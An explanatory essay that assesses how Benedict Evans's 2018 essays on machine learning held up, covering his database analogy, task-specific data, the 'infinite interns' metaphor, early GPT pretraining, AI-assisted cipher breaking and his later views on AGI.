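# Benedict Evans's 2018 essays on machine learning and how well they held up

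## The essays and the comparison with databases

Benedict Evans is a technology analyst who writes mainly for people in business. He started as an equity analyst in investment banking and then held strategy jobs at Orange, Channel 4 and NBC Universal, according to the Computer History Museum's *Benedict Evans*. He joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as a partner and analyst in 2014 and left in 2020 to work independently, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026). His weekly newsletter goes to more than 150,000 people, and the clients he lists in *Presentations* include L'Oréal, Swiss Re, Alphabet and Amazon.

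In 2018, while still at the firm, Evans published two essays on machine learning, which means building software by having a program infer patterns from examples instead of writing the rules by hand. *Ways to think about machine learning* came out on 22 June and *Does AI make strong tech companies stronger?* on 19 December. Evans makes four arguments in them: that machine learning is an enabling layer, a technology that many products are built on and that users stop noticing; that each application of it does one job; that it automates simple judgement at great scale; and that data will not leave a few large companies with everything. He supports the first argument directly by comparing machine learning with the relational database, and the other three also rely on that comparison.

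Andreessen Horowitz, where Evans was an analyst, had invested in several of the companies he used as examples: Instacart in the June essay, and Everlaw and Drishti in the December one. Evans discloses this each time. The investments don't make the examples false, but a venture firm earns its money from new companies, so it was convenient for Evans to believe that machine learning would help them.

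### Cats, rules and examples

Evans explains machine learning using the example of recognising cats. A programmer who wanted software to recognise a cat in a picture used to write rules for finding edges, fur, legs, eyes and pointed ears, then combine them. Evans likens this to building a mechanical horse, which is possible in theory but too complicated in practice. People recognise cats without being able to list the steps, so they cannot give those steps to a machine.

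With machine learning, the programmer instead supplies labelled data, which are examples marked with the right answer. The program gets 100,000 pictures labelled "cat" and 100,000 labelled "no cat", finds what separates the two sets, and produces a model that can sort new pictures. (*AI, Apple and Google*, written two years earlier, uses dogs and a million pictures of each kind. Both numbers are illustrative, and Evans calls the amount of data needed a moving target.) The people involved need to know the right answer for each example, but not how they arrived at it.

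In June, Evans also listed ways of talking about machine learning that he found unhelpful. He objected to the slogan "data is the new oil" and to the idea that Google and China, or Facebook, or Amazon, have all the data. He also objected to the claim "AI will take all the jobs" and to the term "AI" itself, which he thought ended conversations as soon as they began. He proposed that people talk about automation, enabling layers and relational databases instead.

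### What relational databases changed

Suppose a retailer in the mid-1970s wanted a list of every customer who had bought a certain product and lived in a certain city. The retailer already had the data, but databases of the time organized records around the lookups their designers had foreseen, so it might be easy to find one customer's orders but hard to find a product's buyers by city. Evans says that getting such a list usually required a custom engineering project.

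Relational databases, which appeared in the late 1970s, store facts in tables. One table might list each customer's number, name and city, and another each purchase, with the product and the customer's number. To answer the retailer's question, the software finds the purchases of that product, matches their customer numbers against the customer table, and keeps the rows with the right city. The same two tables can also answer questions that nobody planned for. Programmers write such questions in SQL, a query language that became standard in the 1980s. *The Adoption of Machine Learning Will Resemble the Adoption of Databases*, an essay from the investor Index Ventures with the same thesis as Evans's, adds that the older systems demanded far more expertise.

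Evans then traces what databases led to. Oracle sold the databases, and SAP sold software built on them for running large companies. SAP and its rivals made possible global just-in-time supply chains, in which goods arrive as they are needed instead of waiting in warehouses. He writes that these supply chains "gave us Apple and Starbucks".

Evans gives each link in the chain about half a sentence, and the later links are weak. Toyota ran just-in-time production with paper cards before anyone sold a relational database, so databases made possible at most the global version. Still, the chain supports his point that the largest effects appeared several steps away from the firm selling the technology. He concedes that this makes them hard to predict, since someone explaining SQL in 1980 would have had trouble getting from table joins to Salesforce, the company whose software tracks a sales team's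 customers.

His later example of the supermarket is easier to check. *AI eats the world* (Evans 2025), the November edition of a slide presentation he updates twice a year, charts the number of different products in an average American supermarket. Grocery barcodes arrived in 1974, and he credits barcodes and databases together with letting shops manage five times as many products. The chart cannot separate the effects of databases, barcodes and the growth of the shops, but it shows what he means by automation that sounds dull and still changes an industry.

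By the 1990s nearly all business software used a relational database. Nobody thought Salesforce would fail because Oracle had "all the database". Evans expected machine learning to spread in the same way, until almost everything used it and no one cared. He also concluded from the comparison that data is specific to each task and that the suppliers of machine learning would not take all the profit, but both claims need separate arguments.

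The comparison is weakest on errors. A relational query returns exactly the rows that match, while a cat detector returns a guess. Evans describes the patterns as "probabilistic" near the start of the June essay, but he does not ask there how this affects the comparison. A component that is wrong one time in fifty is harder for a company to leave unattended than the database behind its payroll. By the May 2025 edition of the same slides, *AI eats the world*, Evans (2025) had made the problem central and asked what a business can do with automation "if the tech might get it wrong".

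### Old questions, new questions and new data

A company with an enabling layer still has to work out what to do with it. A team at a large American media company told Evans that it could index ten years of video of its presenters interviewing athletes, "but what do we look for?" Evans answered by sorting the uses according to whether the question is new and whether the data is new.

Machine learning may also give better answers to questions a company already asks about data it already has. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, built a system to plan the routes its shoppers take through a store as they collect customers' orders, and Evans reports a 50% improvement. He does not say what improved, whether time, distance or some internal score, or what method the system replaced. Three engineers built it with Keras and TensorFlow, which are free tools from Google, and the size of the team may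 be more telling than the 50% figure.

A company can also ask new questions of data it has held for years. In legal discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side hands over its documents, lawyers could always search emails for a keyword. With machine learning, they can also look for angry or anxious emails, or for threads that don't resemble the rest. Evans returned to this in December, using the example of Everlaw, which makes discovery software. Its model can learn to recognize anxiety from other people's emails, without needing any from the case at hand, whereas grouping similar documents uses only the client's own files.

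The remaining use opens up kinds of data that computers could barely read before: sound, video and above all images, which Evans found by far the most exciting. In his example, a car seat supplier put a neural network (a kind of model loosely inspired by the brain) on a cheap chip with a cheap smartphone camera sensor. The device checks the fabric for wrinkles, whereas previously, Evans says, "a person had to look".

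This idea goes back to *Cameras, ecommerce and machine learning* (Evans, 2016). Evans explained that training a network to detect a person in a picture takes a vast set of images and a data centre, but the finished network can run on a small chip. A manufacturer can put that chip and a camera in a plastic case and sell the device for $10 or $20. He also expected computers to search pictures almost as easily as text, which would turn every magazine archive and video feed into a data set. By October 2019 he could already point to phones that extract the text from a photograph.

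Progress has been slower in shopping. In 2016 he wondered whether a retailer might infer a customer's taste from Instagram photos. The May 2026 edition of *AI eats the world* (Evans, 2026) includes, among its "new questions", a request to look at the user's Instagram and buy some winter coats.

### From phone location to "the new SQL"

In *Learning machine learning* (March 2016), Evans wrote only that "AI" is many different things at many different stages, and that a lot of it would work invisibly, by making computers less stupid. Three months later he compared machine learning with phone location; the comparison with databases came later. He recalled that fifteen years earlier, locating a mobile phone had been "witchcraft", and operators were forecasting revenue from it. Then GPS and wifi lookup made it a routine request for any app. Foursquare could not exist without it, Lyft is better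 for having it, Instagram could manage without it, and an airline's app can just ask which city the customer is in.

In one respect this is the better comparison. Databases went into everything, whereas location mattered enormously to a few products and hardly at all to others, and nobody looking at the early technology thought of using it for taxis. Evans ended the 2016 essay by saying that some machine learning would be everywhere and unnoticed, and some would be "the next Amazon". In the 2018 essays he still allows for the second outcome, with Wal-Mart's early use of databases for stock and logistics as the example, but he puts more emphasis on machine learning becoming unnoticed, just as nobody today would be interested if a retailer announced that it was going to use databases.

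By October 2019 he had a fuller account of how the disappearing happens. Evans, in *The deployment phase of machine learning*, distinguished four stages, all of them under way at once:

1. Companies sell building blocks such as image or voice recognition. Some thrived, but the big cloud computing services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft absorbed most of this business.
2. Existing technology companies go through their products looking for places to use machine learning. Everlaw adds it to legal software, and a security company uses it to look for odd transactions.
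3. New companies form around one complete problem. Descript lets a radio producer edit recorded speech by editing the transcript, and it can rent the voice recognition from a cloud service instead of inventing it.
4. The technology leaves the technology industry. A manufacturer has a camera on a stick over its production line that marks each unit "defect" or "no defect", and an outsourcing consultancy built it.

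In Evans's scheme, Drishti turns the camera on a stick into a full product for analysing production lines. He doubted that anyone should call Drishti an AI company. He noted that big companies have dozens or hundreds of databases from dozens of suppliers, some built in-house and some completely generic. He wrote that "ML is the new SQL" and expected these companies to acquire machine learning in the same piecemeal way.

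### Did it disappear?

Evans made this prediction most boldly in his December 2018 essay, where he wrote that "pretty soon" there would be no "AI" startups, only industrial process analysis companies, legal platform companies, sales optimisation companies and so on.

Evans was largely right about the products of 2018. *Cameras that understand*, published in February 2019, pointed out that most advances in smartphone cameras now come from software, mainly machine learning. People still simply buy a phone with a good camera. Similarly, bank customers do not think about neural networks when fraud detection flags a strange payment. Both uses of machine learning were well under way when Evans wrote, however, so he was describing them more than forecasting them.

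The prediction did not hold for startups. Y Combinator is an American programme that invests in young companies in batches, and Evans has for some years charted its intake in two groups, "AI" and "Other". In the December 2023 version of the slide, from *AI, and everything else*, Evans (2023) asked founders who weren't working on generative AI what was wrong with them. In May 2025 the heading was "(Almost) every new startup is AI". The chart appears again in the May 2026 slides, with batches up to summer 2025. Even if "pretty soon" is stretched to seven years, the "AI" label had become dominant by then.

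The chart may reflect how founders describe their companies more than what they sell. A firm that sells legal software built on a language model has to go in one group or the other, and Evans's whole argument in 2018 was that such a firm is a legal software company. But his prediction was in large part about how companies would describe themselves.

Evans replies that people now use the word "AI" for a newer technology. On a slide from May 2025, he labels databases "super-human memory" in 1975 and software in 2025, and machine learning "AI!" in 2015 and software in 2025. He labels large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, "AI!" in 2025 and, with a question mark, software in 2035. He makes the same forecast in Farnam Street's podcast interview *Benedict Evans*, saying that in ten years "it'll just be software".

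This is reasonable, but the prediction can hardly fail. Evans opens those slides with a line from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that AI is whatever machines can't do yet. If people stop saying "AI" whenever something works reliably, today's AI is bound to become ordinary software eventually, and only the timing could prove wrong. In June 2018 Evans gave a rough date, saying he thought there were "ten to fifteen years" before the search for new uses started getting boring. That period ends between 2028 and 2033, so the forecast is still open. It also fits the history of databases much better than "pretty soon" does. Relational databases took roughly fifteen years to go from a novelty to a part of nearly all business software. Evans thinks the industry realised that neural networks worked in 2013, and fifteen years from then is 2028.

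### Cheap code and missing tools

By 2026 some people in the industry expected AI to replace most business software, since anyone could ask a model to write the tool they needed or to do the task itself. In *AI, tools and transformation*, published that September, Evans (2026) says he thinks they misunderstand where software comes from.

Most people, he argues, do not look at their own work and see tools that could replace parts of it. A good divorce lawyer thinks about clients and cases, not about what better discovery software would do. That is why AI suppliers send "forward-deployed engineers" to walk round a client's office and spot what the staff overlook. Even a natural tool-builder often cannot tell what to build, because the problem is part of some other process, and many successful products followed half a dozen failed attempts at the same thing. Making code cheaper to produce does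 not remove these difficulties, and he had already written on a slide in May that "writing code isn't the hard part".

Then the company has to get people to use the tool. An employee may have an excellent idea for handling invoices, but the process can involve 500 people in five departments, with several systems of record and several sets of regulations. Changing it takes a purchase, a decision and, Evans estimates, an 18-month sales process. He places software on a spectrum from improvised to institutional. PricewaterhouseCoopers hires three or four thousand graduates a year and uses dedicated software to manage them. A firm hiring five uses email and a shared spreadsheet, and a small team inside PricewaterhouseCoopers may do the same if it finds the official system too rigid. When an improvised task becomes frequent, risky and important enough, somebody has to make it official, with security,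 maintenance and an audit trail.

On this view, cheaper software should lead to more software, as it has before. In his November 2025 slides, Evans says companies went from one application in the mainframe era to dozens on PCs, and then to 400 or 500 at a typical large American company once suppliers began renting out software over the internet.

The September essay contains stories but few measurements, and some of its claims are weaker than others. A model with access to a firm's email and spreadsheets could do some of the looking for problems that Evans leaves to the engineer, and might well find that hundreds of people spend an hour a day on the same chore. But it would not have the authority to make five departments change how they pay their bills.

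## Is machine learning one general technology?

In June 2018 Evans thought the most common mistake about machine learning was to see it as "a single, general purpose thing". People who made this mistake imagined that Google and Microsoft had each built one, that IBM had an actual thing called Watson, and that all of this was leading to HAL 9000, the thinking computer in the film *2001*. Evans compared them to people in the 1920s and 30s who pictured steel men walking around factories holding hammers, and people in the 1950s who pictured humanoid robots doing the housework. He pointed out that we got washing machines instead of robot servants.

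A washing machine automates a chore without knowing what water or clothes are, and it can't do the dishes. Each use of machine learning, Evans says, is a washing machine in this sense. Put together from the two essays, his argument goes like this:

1. Each trained system does one job. A translation system cannot recognise cats.
2. The data for one job does not help with another. Records from gas turbines will not teach a system to spot credit card fraud. "Data isn't fungible", as he puts it, meaning that one kind cannot stand in for another.
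3. So each problem needs its own data and its own implementation, and often its own company.
4. So nobody is building a single thing that will grow into HAL 9000.

Evans draws a conclusion about the future from claims about jobs and data that describe the systems of 2018. He has to assume that those systems will stay as they were, and his only support for this is the history of automation. That history includes a large exception, the computer, which took over the work of the typewriter, the adding machine and the filing cabinet.

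In December Evans wrote, in brackets, that the need for task-specific data was "a moving target", because researchers were trying to make learning transfer between data sets. Nothing else in the essay depends on this hedge.

### A general method, a general model or a general mind

It's easy to misread what Evans denied, because "general" can describe three different things.

A technology can be general in the sense that one method works on many problems, and Evans agrees that machine learning is general in this way. In December 2018 he called it "a generalizable technology", since the same approach works for fraud detection and for face recognition.

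"General" can also describe a general-purpose model, one that does many different jobs on request without separate training for each. Evans denies that machine learning produces such models, writing that "each thing you build can only do one thing."

Finally, "general" can describe intelligence like a person's. Evans is more careful about this sense. He says machine learning won't create HAL 9000, then adds in brackets that at least "very few people in the field" expect it to any time soon. He also says that dogs have general intelligence and common sense, which no neural network of the time had.

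In the spring of 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. So most of the field did expect a long wait, as Evans said, though a 10% chance by 2025 is higher than his phrase suggests.

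These forecasts are not very reliable. When Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers a similar question, about when machines could take over every occupation, the date given a 50% chance moved from 45 years away to 122. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. The question also sets a much higher bar than HAL, who could talk, play chess and run a spaceship but did not have to do every job more cheaply than people.

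A survey from the summer of 2018, begun less than three weeks after the June essay, comes closer to Evans's own distinction. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences about two ways that 90% of the tasks people are paid to do might be automated, either by many narrow systems together or by one "broadly capable" system alone. The median respondent gave the narrow systems an even chance within 25 years and the broad system an even chance within 32.5. Respondents evidently expected narrow systems to get there first, but also considered a single broad system plausible.

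This evidence has two problems. More than a quarter of the 164 complete responses came from a conference devoted to human-level AI, whose attendees were more optimistic. Also, Gruetzemacher and colleagues define a broadly capable system as "a single algorithm" used for many tasks. Some respondents could have taken this to mean a general method, which Evans already accepted.

Still, Evans described the research of his day fairly. Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that much AI research aimed at very specialised tasks, such as playing Go or reading mammograms. Researchers' views did not shift quickly afterwards. In a late 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

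### What romance novels taught a model about exams

Evans's claim that data for one job does not help with another was already doubtful when he published it. On 11 June 2018, eleven days before his first essay, OpenAI released what people now call the first GPT paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues.

The paper starts from a shortage. Labelled examples are scarce and expensive, while ordinary text is plentiful. So Radford and colleagues began with pretraining, which means training a model on a very large, broad body of data before putting it to any particular use. They took more than 7,000 unpublished books, among them adventure, fantasy and romance novels, and trained a neural network to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

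L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token that came next, the other u's are the k tokens before it, and Θ is the parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. P is the probability the model assigned to the right token. If the text is "she put the dishes in the" and the next word is "sink", a probability of 0.5 for "sink" has a logarithm of about −0.7, and a probability of 0.01 has a logarithm of about −4.6. Training adjusts Θ a little at a time to bring the total of these logarithms over all the books as near to zero as it can. Engineers usually flip the sign and call the result the loss, which training then lowers. Nobody has to label the text, because the right next word is already in the book.

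The next stage was fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on labelled examples of a single task. Radford and colleagues added one small layer to the network for each task and adjusted the whole model. Three passes through the labelled examples were enough in most cases.

They then compared their model with systems that other researchers had designed for each test, and it scored higher on 9 of 12. On questions from Chinese school English exams it scored 59.0%, against 53.3% for a combination of nine models. On a test drawn from science exams it scored 88.3%, against 83.3%. It scored lower on one data set with only 2,490 examples, 56% against 61.7%, so pretraining did not always make up for a shortage of labelled examples.

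These results are hard to reconcile with "Data isn't fungible", since training on novels had made a model better at exams. The network's design explains only part of the gain. When Radford and colleagues carried over more of the pretrained layers, the scores rose, by up to 9% on one of the tests.

Evans's washing machine comparison still held in 2018, because each fine-tuned copy did only one job. Google released BERT that October, ten weeks before Evans's December essay. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and it also needed fine-tuning. The bigger change came in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, which people could often use without fine-tuning. They wrote an instruction in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and the same model would translate a sentence, answer a question or do a sum. Today's leading models take pictures as well as text, so one system can both translate and recognise cats.

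Evans was writing for business people and could reasonably have missed a paper that was eleven days old, but the idea of transfer was older. Radford and colleagues list earlier work that used pretraining for image classification, speech recognition and translation. Evans's "moving target" was therefore a sensible hedge, and he should have given it more weight.

Evans's examples have held up better than the principle he drew from them. Pretraining on text helps with many jobs because many jobs consist of reading and writing. But a model can't learn from novels, however many it is trained on, which vibration comes before a particular turbine fails, and a model trained on that turbine's records still can't detect a stolen credit card.

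### Finding the anxious emails, twice

The difference is easiest to see in a job that Evans described in both essays, finding the anxious emails among a million that a company has handed over in a lawsuit.

In 2018, a supplier of legal software would decide what counted as anxious, pay people to label thousands of emails "anxious" or "not anxious", and use them to train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. Since the training emails could come from anywhere, the supplier could train the classifier once and sell it to every law firm. The classifier would score each of the million emails, and a lawyer would read those with the highest scores. But if the lawyer then wanted evasive emails, the supplier would have to label thousands more.

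Now the lawyer can ask a general-purpose model to pick out the emails whose writers seem worried about being found out, and to quote the phrase in each that suggests this. To look for evasive emails instead, she changes the instruction. She can also ask for something no classifier of 2018 offered, such as emails that sound calm but contradict what the same person wrote a week earlier.

The purpose-built classifier still has some advantages. It is small, so running it over a million emails costs very little, and its maker has tested it on labelled emails and knows roughly how often it is wrong. A firm using the general-purpose model has no labelled emails, so it doesn't know how many anxious emails the model missed. A careful firm would still have people label a few hundred emails by hand and compare their labels with the model's answers. This check takes far fewer labels than training a classifier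 did.

### A letter to one of Napoleon's generals

The legal supplier knew in advance what job it wanted done, but in the autumn of 2026 people used general-purpose models for a job that hardly anyone had in mind when building them.

Carter Church, an engineer at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, found an enciphered letter from 1809 in an online archive. It was addressed to one of Napoleon's generals and contained about two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. He gave it to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and in six hours he had a readable account of where the French and allied troops stood. He needed to know "very little" about codebreaking or the period, according to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP published in The Straits Times.

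His source was a blurry reproduction from a 1969 French Army journal. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) notes that the model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, which are normally jobs for different specialists. In June 2018, Evans had used handwriting recognition as an example of a system that improves only with more handwriting data.

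One letter would not prove much. It had gone unread for two centuries partly because historians had more important work to do, and Church thinks the older methods would have worked, given time. But Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers and checked Church's solution, told AFP that people using AI had solved most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. The Straits Times adds that researchers were already developing special models for breaking ciphers when general-purpose models produced dozens of solutions, although the washing machine argument implies that the special models should have done better.

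The same report also gives an example on the other side. Historians working on the medieval archives of Notre Dame in Paris use a system trained to transcribe that one collection, 14,600 pages of Latin full of notaries' abbreviations. It gets between 88% and 94% of the characters right. The report does not compare it with a general-purpose model, so it's unclear whether the historians still need a specially trained system or started before a general-purpose model could do the job.

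### Where the washing machines went

Several parts of the 2018 argument survive, mostly in weaker forms.

Performance is still uneven. Evans's slides of May 2026 mention the "jagged frontier", a common name for the way models succeed at one task and fail at another that looks no harder. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because AI has too little related material to work from. Evans made a similar point about data in 2018.

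Companies' own data also still matters. A general-purpose model has no access to a firm's contracts or customer complaints unless somebody supplies them. On the same slide, Evans lists "proprietary data" among the things a developer has to add to a model to make useful software.

Most of all, Evans still expects people to buy products built for particular jobs. He made the case in *Unbundling AI* in 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. He wrote that with large language models "one piece of software could become any tool", which he saw as a real change from voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. People could ask Alexa anything, but it could answer only the ten or fifty kinds of question that someone at Amazon had prepared by hand. It could give cricket scores only if someone had built a module for them.

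But a box that accepts any request doesn't show users what to ask for. Evans compares it to a blank spreadsheet. A small firm can handle its invoices in Excel, but it may prefer QuickBooks, which does little else. He predicted that in many cases developers would hide the general-purpose system behind products with single-purpose user interfaces, "even if those UIs are pretty thin". In a July 2024 passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, he added that language models are wrong too often for a raw prompt and a raw answer to be enough. The single-purpose products that Evans's metaphor likens to washing machines and dishwashers now run on the same underlying model.

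The best evidence for this comes from software that predates AI. Evans noted in September 2026 that Carta is a $4 billion company that "manages one spreadsheet for your CFO". The chief financial officer could have kept that spreadsheet in Excel instead.

His evidence from chatbots is harder to interpret. One of the May 2026 slides shows that at least 80% of ChatGPT's users sent it fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Evans concludes that "General use needs 'apps'". He may be right, but some of those people may not have had more to ask. And by his own figures, more than 900 million people a week were using ChatGPT, for all sorts of purposes, which doesn't fit the idea of machine learning as a set of single-purpose machines, like washing machines.

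Another slide in the same set describes AI as "a new general purpose technology". Economists use the term for technologies that spread through most industries, such as electricity, even if a particular motor only turns a drum. Databases would qualify too. The label doesn't really depart from Evans's 2018 view, since he had believed from the start that machine learning would go into everything. He was wrong to expect each model to do only one job, but the slide doesn't cover that.

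### HAL 9000 again

Although the 2018 essays are not about safety, the washing machine argument had an implication for people who feared a single very powerful AI. If each system learns one job from its own data, then improving fraud detection does not make any other system more capable, and many different companies own the systems. On this view, a bad system could do harm in its own job but could not turn out to be good at another. The essays otherwise touch on the subject only in a remark about bias and a mention of HAL as an example of muddled thinking.

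This was never complete protection, since many narrow systems could together transform a society. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention one such model of the future, the researcher Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services".

The reassurance that a system "only washes clothes" is weaker still once one model does many jobs. More pretraining can improve a model at many things together, including some that its makers never thought to test. Church's cipher is a harmless case, but a model that can break an old code without special training may have other skills that nobody asked for. This doesn't show that the model has aims of its own or that people will lose control of it. Those claims need separate arguments, but the reassurance is no longer an answer to them.

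Evans has since changed his answer. In *Ways to think about AGI* (May 2024), he no longer treated artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software with something equivalent to human intelligence, as a confusion. He said he knew of no reason why it should be impossible, and that nobody has a theory of what general intelligence is or why language models work so well. He contrasted this with the Apollo programme, whose engineers knew how far away the moon was and how much thrust they needed. In his analogy, people working on AI keep making the rocket bigger and it seems to be getting closer, but no one can say how far it has to go.

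Evans is also less willing now to rely on the opinions of people in the field. He cited them in 2018, though only in brackets. In 2024 he wrote that averaging the guesses of AI scientists doesn't produce certainty, just as surveying theologians wouldn't settle the nature of God. This seems right, and it counts against his own earlier appeal to expert opinion as much as against anyone else's forecast.

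Evans makes two replies to the "doomers", his word for people who think AGI could threaten humanity. First, he says they often build the danger into their definition of AGI by assuming a machine that is far cleverer than people and able to escape any control. Second, he doubts that anyone could stop AGI even if the doomers are right, because the methods are public and the chips will spread. This second reply is about what governments can do and doesn't address how large the danger is.

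Evans expects AI to become just more software "by default", as it did in every earlier wave. He admits that this is the answer he prefers, which isn't much of an argument. In the same essay, he warns against reasoning that people were wrong before and so must be wrong now. The earlier waves are also a poor guide because they produced software that did one job at a time.

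## Infinite interns: automating simple judgement at scale

Evans sorted the uses of machine learning by question and data, and he also described the sort of person who could do the work. Spotting a wrinkle in a car seat doesn't take 20 years of experience, he wrote, and "really just needs a mammal brain". Software can do such work at a much larger scale. In his favourite metaphor, machine learning "gives you infinite interns, or, perhaps, infinite ten year olds".

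Evans mentions two rival metaphors. One of his colleagues thought machine learning would do anything you could train a dog to do. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, thought it would do anything a person could do in less than a second. Both describe how hard a task can be but leave out how many times it can be done, which is what interested Evans. For example, anyone can hear that a customer is angry, but no company can pay people to listen to every call.

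The dog analogy explains bias better than the intern analogy, though, because a dog, unlike an intern, can't explain its decisions. Evans suggests asking what exactly the dog has learnt, what was in its training data, and how anyone would find out. Suppose a company trains a system on calls that its staff have marked "angry", and the staff were quicker to mark callers with a certain accent. The system may partly learn to detect the accent, and it will still look accurate if the company tests it against more of the staff's labels.

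### "It might never get to the intern"

Evans illustrates the metaphor with a pile of photos. A child of ten could separate the men from the women, a teenager of fifteen could judge which photos were cool, and an intern could pick out one that was really interesting. In 2018, Evans thought machine learning matched the ten-year-old and perhaps the fifteen-year-old, but that it "might never get to the intern."

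This is odd, since he had promised infinite interns one paragraph earlier. By the end of the passage he asks what you would do with a million fifteen-year-olds. He seems to use "intern" in two senses. In the slogan it means anyone without expertise, but in the photo example it means someone who has worked in the office long enough to know what her employer would find interesting.

People agree less about the right answers to the older sorters' tasks, although the photos are no harder to see. Nearly everyone would sort the men from the women in the same way, so labelled examples are easy to get. People disagree about what is cool, but a company could survey a thousand teenagers and train a model on the majority view. Whether a photo is interesting depends on who wants it and why, and a picture editor may not know what she wants until she sees it.

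### A million calls a day

To illustrate the call centre example with invented numbers, suppose a company takes a million five-minute calls a day. That is about 83,300 hours of talk, and listening to it all would take about 11,900 people working seven hours each.

Now suppose that 1% of a million callers are angry, and that a system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 angry callers and 49,500 calm ones. The manager receives 58,500 flags, of which about 15% are correct.

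In general, the share of flags that are right is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of callers who are angry, c is the share of those that the system catches, and f is the share of the other callers that it wrongly flags. The result depends heavily on p. If the company tested the system on a half-and-half mix of angry and calm calls, 95% of its flags would be right. In use they are mostly wrong, because angry callers are rare.

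So automating judgement creates checking work. Listening to all the flagged calls would take about 700 people the company did not need before. The company could set the system to flag fewer calls. If the system caught only 60% of the angry callers but wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the rest, it would raise 10,950 flags, 55% of them right, and 130 people could check them. But it would miss 4,000 angry callers instead of 1,000.

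The system is still well worth having. Fifty people can listen to 4,200 calls a day, and they will find about 650 angry customers if they pick from the original 58,500 flagged calls, compared with about 42 if they pick from all calls at random.

Evans did not discuss checking in 2018, but he added it to the metaphor in *AI and the automation of work* (2023). He wrote that the last wave of machine learning gave companies interns who could read anything, "but you had to check", and that language models add interns who can write anything, whose work you also have to check. Checking writing can be much more work. Someone can listen to a flagged call in five minutes, but a person who knows contract law has to go through a draft contract line by line. Evans mentions a lawyer who asked ChatGPT for precedents and received things that only looked like precedents.

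How much checking a company needs depends on how serious an error would be. In his December 2022 essay *ChatGPT and the Imagenet moment*, Evans imagines asking for a scene from *Alien* as directed by Wes Anderson. No one will complain if the result is 92% accurate, but a computer program that is 98% right may not run at all.

The cost of checking also depends on who does it. Google's search engine ranks pages automatically, then shows ten results and leaves the user to pick one. Evans calls this "manual curation by billions of users", and it costs Google almost nothing because users want to look at the results anyway. A call centre has no comparable group of users to check its system's output.

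### One very fast intern

Evans conceded in 2018 that in some fields machine learning can find patterns no person would recognise. His example was AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. He said it started with the rules and a board and played more games against itself than a person could in many lifetimes. That description fits AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, but the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned from records of human games. Evans compared such a system to one extremely fast intern who looks at ten million images and comes back to report a pattern that started showing up around the third million.

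Evans limited this to fields narrow enough that people can give the system the rules or a score, but deep enough that looking at all the data might turn up something new. Go meets both conditions. Noughts and crosses isn't deep enough because there is nothing left to find in it, and fiction isn't narrow enough because nobody can write down how to score a novel.

In the December 2022 essay, Evans explains why the score matters so much by comparing AlphaGo with the proverbial monkeys who type at random until they produce Shakespeare. Both make enormous numbers of attempts, but AlphaGo can play a game to the end and use the result to score its moves. The monkeys' output would include plays better than Shakespeare's, but no one could read enough of it to find them. Evans argues that, in the same way, a model could produce more disco on request but would have no score to show that people were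 ready for punk.

A score is useful both in training and afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a program makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds that scored well. AlphaGo learned from wins and losses. Developers now train general-purpose models similarly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Once a model is in use, people can run the same kind of check to throw out its mistakes without reading them.

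By May 2026 Evans had turned this into a general test. On one slide, he contrasts older software, which can automate anything people can describe in logical steps, with AI, which can also automate anything with enough training data and "anything where verification is scalable". Scalable verification means checking large numbers of answers automatically and with few resources. The slogan "AI gives you infinite interns" appears a few slides later, followed by a choice between a million interns and one intern who is a million times faster.

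The two additions roughly match the two kinds of intern. With enough labelled calls, a company gets its crowd of listeners, and with automatic checking, it gets something like AlphaGo. However, Evans's own example of the fast intern, which listens to a million calls every day and tells you what it notices, can only partly be checked automatically. A company can check against its records whether customers who ask about refunds tend to leave, but it has no automatic way to check whether that pattern was the one worth noticing.

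### "We're not automating experts"

Evans mostly meant by this sentence that machine learning did not have to match experts to be useful, just as Excel was useful without being an artificial accountant. That was true in 2018 and still is. But a reader could easily have concluded, wrongly, that experts' work was out of reach.

Mathematics is the clearest case of a field that fits Evans's condition. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that it originally ran to 17.4 million lines and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Nobody could have read the long version, but people only needed to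 read the short statement of the theorem to confirm that it was the right one. The checker could do the rest. Claude could also try any shortcut, because the checker would reject a proof with a gap in it.

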